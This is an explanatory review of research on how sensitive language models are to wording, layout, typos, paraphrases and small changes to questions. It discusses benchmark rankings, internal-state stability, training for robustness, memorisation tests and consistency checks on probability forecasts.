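Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points, and model size made little difference. The effect of layout changes varied much more between models. Adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around a prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points and GPT-5's by less than one.

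The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B also fell almost steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors to each prompt. With Qwen3-8B, they applied two kinds of change one after the other to questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic subjects. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 percent, far more than either change alone, and the order of the changes affected the result. People who type quickly often make several kinds of error in one message, so testing one change at a time may underestimate how much accuracy falls on their messages.

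All the kinds of change together accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Since paraphrases lowered average scores so little, much of this variance probably comes from typing errors and layout changes. The share was over half for MMLU and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and smaller for the other four benchmarks.

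### Do rankings survive?

Many readers use benchmarks to choose between models, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't matter to them if every model drops equally. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and a single change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases.

This figure counts any change in the ranking, even if two models with nearly equal scores swap places. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, shows how large the changes were. Among six models, it falls to 0.94 if two adjacent models swap places, and to 0.66 if one model moves three places and the three it passes each move one. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations between 0.87 and 0.91, equivalent to about two swaps. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt gave 0.63 to 0.67, enough to change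 which model a reader would choose. Rankings were steadier when the prompt included a few solved examples, perhaps because the examples showed the models what form of answer to give.

Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased benchmark questions for 34 models and found that scores fell but rankings stayed largely the same. The two results are compatible because paraphrasing affects results less than changing the layout does, and a ranking of 34 models that differ widely in ability is less likely to change than a ranking of six fairly similar models.

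### How much of the change comes from the test?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues conclude that rigid grading causes much of the reported sensitivity to wording. For example, a program that accepts only the letter B will reject "the second option" even when B is the second option. Rigid grading may explain some of the losses from added quotation marks. It is a poor explanation for the SimpleQA results, because Faghih and colleagues used language models to grade those answers by meaning.

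Faulty paraphrases are a more serious problem for that study, particularly in arithmetic. On GSM8K, all 13 models had a lower mean accuracy on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, by 3 to 6 points. Annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6 percent of pairs. If the paraphrase had a different correct answer from the original in about two thirds of those pairs, that would explain all of GPT-4.1's 4.3-point drop.

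Stricter checking supports this suspicion for the strongest models. When GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase, the share of GSM8K questions on which a model's original result differed from its most common one fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-0.6B, it rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8 percent. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain a third to a half of the changes in the strongest models and almost none in the weakest.

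In ProtectionBench, which poses choices between a person or animal and an object, Li and colleagues tested four newer models, all from 2026. They gave each model 262 prompts in the original wording and in one paraphrase, and sampled four answers to each version. The share of answers that put the person or animal first went from 14.7 to 11.7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 17.4 to 19.5 percent for GLM 5.3 Flash and from 16.7 to 15.7 percent for Kimi K3. The 95 percent confidence interval for each of these three changes included zero. The share for Jev 1.13, a model built to choose between fixed options, went from 78.6 to 73.0 percent.

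These are averages, so opposite changes could cancel out, as they did on SimpleQA. Comparing single answers would not show whether rewording caused a change either, because the models' answers often varied even when the wording stayed the same. On the full set of 285 original prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each gave differing answers across four samples for 35 to 38 percent of the prompts.

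More reasoning made these repeated choices more consistent in most of the models Li and colleagues tested. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of prompts with no contradiction among the four samples rose from 65 to 90 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 25 to 84 percent for MiniMax M3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 92 percent both without reasoning and at the maximum setting.

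### Facts and opinions

Researchers also use survey questions to infer a model's political views or values, and often ask each question only once. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared how steady models' answers to opinion and factual questions are. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three factual benchmarks and three sets of opinion items, including the World Values Survey. All the questions were multiple-choice, and sampling was off.

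Opinion questions were scored only on consistency because they have no reference answer. If a model gives its most common answer to 9 out of 10 versions of a prompt, its consistency on that prompt is 0.9. Averaged over all kinds of change, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
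| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Opinions were less steady under every kind of change, though the two groups barely differed when words were replaced with near-synonyms. The gap was widest when the layout or the order of the options changed. A model with no settled position may answer based on other features of the prompt, such as which option comes first. Its answer is then weak evidence of its values, and a researcher who reversed the options might place the same model elsewhere on a political scale.

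The paraphrases in this study reworded the instruction, so the results don't show the effect of rewording the survey question itself. The option-order figure of 0.485 for factual questions is surprisingly low, because a model that picks the correct option for most questions, whatever the order, would score well above it. If the grading program compared letters instead of the options' contents, a perfectly consistent model would look inconsistent, since reordering gives the same option a different letter. The option-order results therefore need more caution than the rest of the table.

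Kamal and colleagues also found that no model was equally steady under every kind of change, so a single robustness score would hide these differences. Qwen was steadier than the others when the answer options were reordered. Llama and Mistral were very steady on several factual tests but much less steady on opinion questions with reordered options.

### Does a model that fails have the answer?

A model that fails a question in its original wording but succeeds on a paraphrase may still be able to answer the question. The table shows how often this happened with GPT-4.1 in the study by Faghih and colleagues. All figures are percentages. The table uses the lower of the two published figures for strict accuracy in mathematics.

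| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy | Failed originals with at least one paraphrase right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 20.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 94.0 | 70.0 | 96.5 | 48.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 94.4 | 84.6 | 96.5 | 37.5 |

The percentages in the last column are less reliable where the model failed few of the original questions. GPT-4.1 failed only 8 on MATH-500, so 37.5 percent is three questions. On GSM8K, the figure is based on 28 out of 58. A model that correctly answers another wording of an arithmetic problem may also have simply avoided a careless mistake the second time.

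SimpleQA gives the best evidence about failed retrieval, because its answers are hard to guess and GPT-4.1 failed more than 600 of its questions. For about 130 of these, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly, which suggests failed retrieval. This share was highest for GPT-4.1, the model with the most knowledge, compared with 16.3 percent for GPT-4o, 8.8 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.0 percent for Qwen3-32B. Most failures on obscure facts therefore look like missing knowledge, at least with the paraphrases tested.

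These rates may overstate how often a model has an answer it fails to give, since each paraphrase is another chance to guess correctly. They may also understate it, since an untested wording might have produced the answer to one of the remaining questions.

### What changes inside the model?

Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings lead a model into different internal states, which activate different associations, but they did not look inside the models to check. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside 16 open models in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, uses 76,766 prompts to present 4,411 items about facts and mathematics in other words, formats, contexts and languages.

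For each prompt, Shi and colleagues recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it produced the first token of its answer. They then measured the distance between the states for two prompts. Most of the movement from one state to the other was the same for every item. A new format, for example, pushes all the states in roughly the same direction. This shared movement accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the squared distance, and they removed it to see how far each item had moved on its own.

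They then divided the remaining distance by the typical distance between two different items of the same type, such as the birthplaces of two different people. If the result is d, the item's stability is

1 / (1 + d),

with d combined over the kinds of change and the last quarter of the model's layers. A score of 1 means that the item didn't move. A score of 0.5 means that it moved as far as the usual distance between two different facts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual items, so even after the correction, a changed prompt often moved a fact further than that.

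Shi and colleagues tested whether stability predicts later correctness. Using only items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording, they calculated stability from all but one kind of change, then checked the model's answers on the remaining kind. Qwen2.5-7B was right 83.8 percent of the time on the more stable items and 66.3 percent on the less stable ones. Two items that a benchmark would score equally can therefore differ considerably in how likely the model is to answer them correctly when the prompt changes.

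The measure is much weaker at predicting single failures. Shi and colleagues built a program that used the model, the type of fact and the kind of wording change to predict which answers would change. They scored it by how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen changed answer than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Adding the movement of the model's internal state as an input raised this score by only 1.2 percentage points. The link between this movement and changed answers may also have a common cause, since a fact that appears often in training text could be both more stable internally and easier to answer under any wording.

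Shi and colleagues tested the role of the internal state more directly. They ran a changed prompt, replaced its state with the one from the original wording, and checked whether the correct answer came back. When they replaced the state in the last quarter of the layers, the correct answer came back 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they used the state from a different item of the same type. About halfway through the model, the two rates were almost equal, at 38 and 36 percent.

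This shows that the late states carry information about the particular answer, but not that unstable storage of a fact caused the failure. By the last layers the model may already have selected its answer, in which case copying the state would simply copy that answer. The result fits the "Greek" case from Yu and colleagues, in which the later layers shifted towards a wrong answer under both paraphrases.

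Larger models were sometimes less stable internally. The 32B version of Qwen2.5 had higher average accuracy than the 14B version (81.1 versus 78.4 percent) but lower average stability (0.480 versus 0.545). The two largest versions of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same pattern. The stability measure is therefore more useful for comparing items within a model than for ranking models.

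### Asking in several wordings

The results of Faghih and colleagues suggest that asking a question in several wordings and taking a vote seldom improves accuracy. In most of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the most common result was correct no more often than the result on the original wording. For GPT-4.1, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 3.5.

Their count treats all wrong answers as one group, which makes it stricter than a real vote. Suppose a model gives the correct year, 1912, under three wordings and five different wrong years under five others. A real vote would choose 1912, but the count would mark the question wrong because five of the eight answers are wrong. A real vote might therefore get somewhat more questions right, but it would still fail whenever the model makes the same mistake under most wordings.

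Faghih and colleagues also had each model write its own paraphrases of a question. The model then answered once, given the original question and all the paraphrases together, so there was no vote among several answers. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-4.1's share rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

The method mainly made weaker models answer more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7 points, so the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19 to 15 percent. Wrong answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 76.3 percent. GPT-4o instead declined more questions, so it gave fewer correct answers, but the share of its attempts that were right rose from 45 to 49 percent. A developer who adopts this method should therefore count wrong answers and refusals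 as well as correct answers.

Another approach is to rewrite a vague request before the model answers it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 instructions, made ten variants of each, and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions whose answers scored well in every variant tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". A program that added such terms and directions to requests for code reduced the variation in scores by 40.7 percent.

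Xie and colleagues describe the link between high scores and low variation as a scaling law. Part of this link follows from how the answers are scored, because an average of 98 out of 100 leaves little room for variation, and one very poor answer both lowers the average and raises the variation. Some of their variants also added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording. Rewriting can also change the question. A person who asks a model to "check the inputs" may want to know whether the data make sense, and a program that rewrites this as a request to validate parameters keeps only one possible meaning.

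### Training models to ignore the wording

Methods that work on the prompt have to run again for every question. The alternative is to change the model, most simply by training it on several phrasings of each instruction instead of one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that this mainly makes the model more accurate and doesn't reliably make its answers more consistent when the wording changes.

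Sadrieh's master's thesis offers a partial explanation. During training, each example pushes each of the model's weights up or down by an amount called the gradient. Different phrasings of the same example can push a weight in opposite directions. This happened for 57 percent of the weights being trained, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

Suppose three phrasings push a weight by +3, +2 and −2. Ordinary training averages them and moves the weight by +1. One of Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest pushes, finds the prevailing direction among the rest, and averages only the pushes in that direction. If it keeps all three pushes here, the weight moves by +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops pushes at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then resolves conflicts in the same way.

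Sadrieh tested both methods on four models from two families. When all of a model's weights were trained, the methods cut the variation in results between phrasings of the same example by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Two older approaches did worse. One penalises a model for giving different answers to different phrasings, and the other for representing those phrasings differently internally. Both worked on tasks like those in training but not on new ones.

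The thesis also shows that looking for the best phrasing has limited value, because a given phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54 percent of the variation came from how particular phrasings combined with particular examples, and on some tasks more than 70 percent did. A company that tests ten versions of its instructions and keeps the one with the highest average will still be using a poor version for many of its customers' questions.

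Training for stability can also help when a developer corrects a single fact in a model. Editing methods change the weights so that the model gives a new answer, but it may give that answer only to the wording used for the edit. Shi and colleagues added a training step that takes account of how stable the edited fact is inside the model. When they used the editing method MEMIT on Llama 2 7B, this step raised the share of other wordings that produced the new answer from 54 to 69 percent. The edits also disturbed unrelated facts more often, by about one percentage point.

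## How often do models fail when the question itself changes slightly?

A slight change to a question gives the model a new problem to solve, so a failure can have several causes. If a model solves a problem about boxes of 12 pencils but not the same problem about boxes of 18, it may have memorised the first answer, followed a surface pattern that happened to work the first time, or found the larger numbers harder. Many studies report how often models fail on these altered questions, but fewer can identify the cause.

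### Changed names and numbers

The answer to "Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many are left?" is 39. If Omar buys 7 boxes of 18 pencils and gives away 35, the steps are the same but the answer is 91. *LPDS* (2026) describes the templates that produce sibling questions like these. A template fixes the variables, the limits on their values and the steps of the solution, but leaves the names and numbers open. A program can then calculate the correct answer to every sibling.

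In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by using templates to generate 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems. They tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Other researchers took the drop as a sign of memorisation, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still treats it as one.

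In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the open models. With only 100 original questions, luck on five of them moves a model's score by five points. After allowing for differences in difficulty between templates, they found a statistically significant change in performance for only 8 of the 20 models. A change counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20, so about one of the 20 models would show such a change even if no model's underlying performance differed. The other 12 may still have a weakness that is too small to detect with 100 original questions.

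Długosz and colleagues also found that the siblings tend to contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which gives 2.6 for Mia's pencils and 3.6 for Omar's. After they controlled for this, the gap between originals and siblings was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those four may have done worse on the siblings only because the arithmetic was harder.

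They then changed the worked examples that came before each problem. The gap disappeared for Phi-2 when the examples led it to write a short program instead of calculating in words, which suggests that arithmetic mistakes had caused the gap. It disappeared for Gemma 2B when the model first listed the given quantities. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they had left was reliance on patterns from training, though they admit that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same results.

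Writing code doesn't seem to help in general. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three methods on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Accuracy fell least when the model reasoned in words, but the differences between methods were not significant. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 models, all with fewer than 30 billion weights and all from the original 2024 list, so their results provide little evidence about current models.

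### A small edit that reverses the answer

"QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" is true, but changing "Japan" to "the UK" makes it false. A model that recognises only the topic will label both sentences true or both false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 such pairs for *Belief in the Machine* and used them to test 15 models.

One task has the form "I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK. Do I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The models answered correctly 92.1 percent of the time for true beliefs and 54.4 percent for false ones. They seem to have confused what the user believes with what is true. The models must therefore have answered both questions in a true-false pair correctly between 46.5 percent (92.1 + 54.4 − 100) and 54.4 percent of the time.

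Some edits are larger than they need to be. One true sentence puts absolute zero at −273.15°C, while its false partner puts it at −274.15°F "at sea level", which changes the number and the scale and adds a condition. If a model misjudges the false sentence, the tester can't tell which change caused the error.

An edit can also leave a question with no answer. If Mia has 12 pencils and gives away 15 of them, the model should point out that this is impossible. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on several kinds of unanswerable question made from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The models reliably refused to answer when essential information was missing, but all four did poorly when the premise was impossible and tended to calculate an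 answer anyway.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), however, o4-mini detected 99 percent of 380 contradictory descriptions of an imaginary map, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to report an inconsistency. Ordinary word problems contain no such hint, which may be why o4-mini did worse on them.

### A description instead of a name

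"In which month was Lord Byron's only legitimate child born?" has the same correct answer as "In which month was Ada Lovelace born?", but the model first has to work out who the person is, which gives it another chance to make a mistake.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions. One was a paraphrase, and the other described the main people or things instead of naming them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

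| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when descriptions replaced names, but ordinary paraphrasing accounts for 5.1 of those points. The remaining 1.9 points amount to about two questions per model, so the study provides little evidence that descriptions reduce accuracy more than ordinary paraphrases do.

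Some of the figures are also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, but it scored barely above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests a problem with how its answers were extracted. The study's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0 percent for the original questions instead of 61.5, which would make the drop 11.5 points. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, did much better on them than on the originals, while four of the other five models did worse.

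A tester could measure the effect of descriptions more directly by also asking who each description refers to. If a model correctly names Ada Lovelace as Byron's child and correctly states when Lovelace was born, but gives a wrong answer when asked when Byron's child was born, the difficulty lies in combining the two facts.

### Irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². They then changed the area to 20, 40 and 80 m², which does not affect the energy. The model correctly answered 36 joules every time, but it assigned that answer a probability 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, a change that a count of correct answers would not show.

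Their benchmark has 155 sets of four prompts like these. A program solves the physics symbolically and confirms that the changed detail cannot affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues call a set sensitive if the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first prompt and any of the other three. Of 140 sets, 50.0 percent were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the measure uses the largest of three falls and excludes rises, it overstates the effect of a typical change.

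Some problems seem to be risky for both models. Of Llama's 32 sensitive sets, 25 were also sensitive for the other model, while chance alone would give an overlap of about 16. The paper treats 25 as a small overlap and concludes that sensitivity depends on the combination of model and problem.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models whether true statements were correct, then asked again after showing them 100 invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Models withdrew up to 36.3 percent of their correct judgements. Stronger models may be better at ignoring such material. Golsefid found that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled extra context in arithmetic problems well, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 80 percent of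 its usual level.

### Implied facts and reversed relations

Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model that can recall the venue and its location has the facts needed to name the city of that gig. If it can't name the city, the tester should check that it can recall both facts before blaming its reasoning.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) tests whether a model knows each fact by asking about it ten times, and counts the fact as known if no wrong answer is more common than the correct one. This rule is lenient, since one correct answer and nine different wrong ones would pass. A model that recalls each of two facts 60 percent of the time, independently, will recall both only 36 percent of the time, so it would often fail a question that requires both even if its reasoning were perfect.

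The same fact can also answer a reversed question. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" can be reversed to "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with two direct and two reversed questions about each. The models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. This suggests that they often have the information but can't retrieve it when the question is reversed.

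Calderon and colleagues also report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but can't recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Their definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model can reproduce it in either of two tasks that supply the preceding Wikipedia text, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 92 percent chance of passing each question, it would fail at least one for 28 percent of facts. The multiple-choice comparison is therefore stronger evidence of failed retrieval.

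Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, it did not reliably make the Qwen3 models more consistent on short facts, perhaps because those models had stored fewer of them.

The order of facts in the training data seems to explain much of the difficulty with reversed questions. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. But a model that can answer in both directions may still store each one separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found signs of this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), which compared training methods that improve reversed answers.

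A tester must also reverse the relation correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names may not produce a valid question. If Tom is Mary's father, then Mary is Tom's child, not his father. The reversed question also needs a single answer. "Which band played at the Boardwalk?" is unsuitable because many bands played there.

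### Forecasts that must fit together

Probabilities can contradict each other too. Suppose a model gives a party a 0.65 chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, gives a 0.45 chance that the party will not win. The two forecasts add up to 1.10, but exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the true probabilities must add up to 1. If the true probability of a win is t, the errors in the two forecasts add up to

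(0.65 − t) + (0.45 − (1 − t)) = 0.10,

whatever t is. At least one forecast must therefore be too high by 0.05 or more. The tester knows this before the election and without a reference answer, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

A bettor could exploit the mistake if the model treated its forecasts as fair prices. She would sell the model one ticket for $0.65 that pays $1 if the party wins, and another for $0.45 that pays $1 if it doesn't. She would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whether or not the party won.

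Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. If the model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the score is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is 0 when p, the forecast for a question, and q, the forecast for its negation, add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.65 and 0.45 score about 0.010, just above the 0.01 threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score 0.057 because the second forecast gives the negation a 1 percent chance while the first implies 11 percent.

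OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58 percent of questions from prediction markets and 52 percent of questions based on news articles. It failed about as often on paraphrases, which should have received the same forecast, with rates of 56 and 53 percent. Its negation failures may therefore come mostly from ordinary variation between answers rather than from misunderstanding the word "not".

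*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gives for an event and its negation should add up to 1. The average squared difference between their sum and 1 was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the typical gap was about 0.47. A few very large errors could produce much of this. If the model misread the negation and answered 0.9 to both questions, the squared error would be 0.64, so making this mistake in 7 percent of pairs would be enough to produce the 0.047 average.

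Combining forecasts from different models can also make them inconsistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) took the forecast for each possible outcome from a different model. The three forecasts for which party would win the 2026 election for governor of New York were 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which add up to 1.33 instead of 1. Each model might have given consistent forecasts if asked about all three outcomes.

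Current models do much better when all the evidence is in the prompt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models and found that they passed almost all simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. GPT-5.1 had searched and reasoned separately for each question, so it may have based related forecasts on different evidence.

Potash also used a harder check. Suppose a model puts the chance that a source is careful at 0.7. It puts the chance that the source's claim is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be

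0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

On such problems, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, equivalent to about 6 points for probabilities near 50 percent. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps persisted. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's often stayed on the same side of zero, so asking again would not remove them.

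### Are consistent forecasts more accurate?

A model can pass many consistency checks even if its forecasts are uninformative. If it answers 50 percent to every question, its forecasts for an event and its negation always add up to 1. The model would fail a check on three exclusive outcomes, because its forecasts would add up to 1.5. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that would pass that check too, by giving each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3.

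Inconsistency is still a useful warning of error. In all seven models Potash tested, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers tended to go with larger errors in the direct answer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly unavoidable, because when two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The direct answer was usually less accurate than the calculated one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but more accurate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

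Removing an inconsistency does not always make forecasts more accurate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 0.45 removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

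Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their method lowered this error by 9.3 percent. When the second model was given the forecasts without the reasoning, it lowered the error by only 2.7 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from sharing evidence between questions. Averaging ten forecasts for the same question lowered the error by 6.6 percent.

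### Memorisation, difficulty or a surface pattern?

A model that has memorised a problem should do better on it than on slightly changed versions of it. To test this explanation, a tester needs problems the model cannot have seen. *USA* (2026) uses 33 problems from a mathematics competition held in February 2026, which are new to any model trained before then. But a lower score on a new competition could also mean that its problems are harder. With 33 problems, the margin of error for a model that solves half of them is about 17 percentage points.

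A better control is to write new problems after the model's training and make siblings of those too. If the model also does worse on the siblings of problems it cannot have seen, memorisation is not the reason. The wrong answers can also be evidence, since a model that answers 39 to the problem about Omar's pencils has probably repeated the answer to Mia's.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested for memorisation by hiding parts of MMLU questions and asking models to restore them. The models restored a missing word exactly in 47 percent of cases and a missing wrong option in 14 percent. Combining these tests with a looser rule for wrong options, they report signs of memorisation for 72.5 percent of questions. That figure is probably too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. They could check this by hiding words in newly written questions, where a model could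 succeed only by guessing.

They also argue that accuracy fell most on the subjects whose questions are easiest to find online, but with about 17 questions per subject, comparisons between subjects are weak evidence either way. Law and ethics each lost 19.8 points when descriptions replaced names. Mathematics lost only 5.1 points, although science and mathematics questions were the most likely to appear online, at 18.1 percent.

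The second explanation is that the sibling is harder. A tester can match the siblings to the original by the size of the numbers and the number of steps, or adjust for these differences as Długosz and colleagues did. A tester can also make many siblings and treat the original as one of the group. If the original is no easier than the rest, about half of the siblings should be easier and half harder for a model that hasn't memorised the original. A consistent advantage for the originals, averaged over many templates, would then need an explanation other than difficulty.

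Mishra and colleagues checked for difficulty in a different way. They trained a program to predict, from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state, which physics problems would be sensitive to irrelevant details. It ranked a sensitive problem above a stable one 76 percent of the time. Sensitive problems tended to be harder, but the figure was still 74 percent after the researchers removed the part of the prediction that difficulty could explain.

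To check whether a model is following a surface pattern, a tester can change the suspected feature, keep the difficulty and the correct answer the same, and see whether the errors change. In one of the physics problems, the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton metres and the irrelevant detail was another torque. When that detail was 6.9, the probability of the correct answer was more than 20,000 times lower than in the first version. The closeness of the two numbers seems to explain this failure, but across 100 sets of problems, closeness to the answer hardly predicted the size of the effect (the correlation was 0.07), so it can explain only some of the failures.
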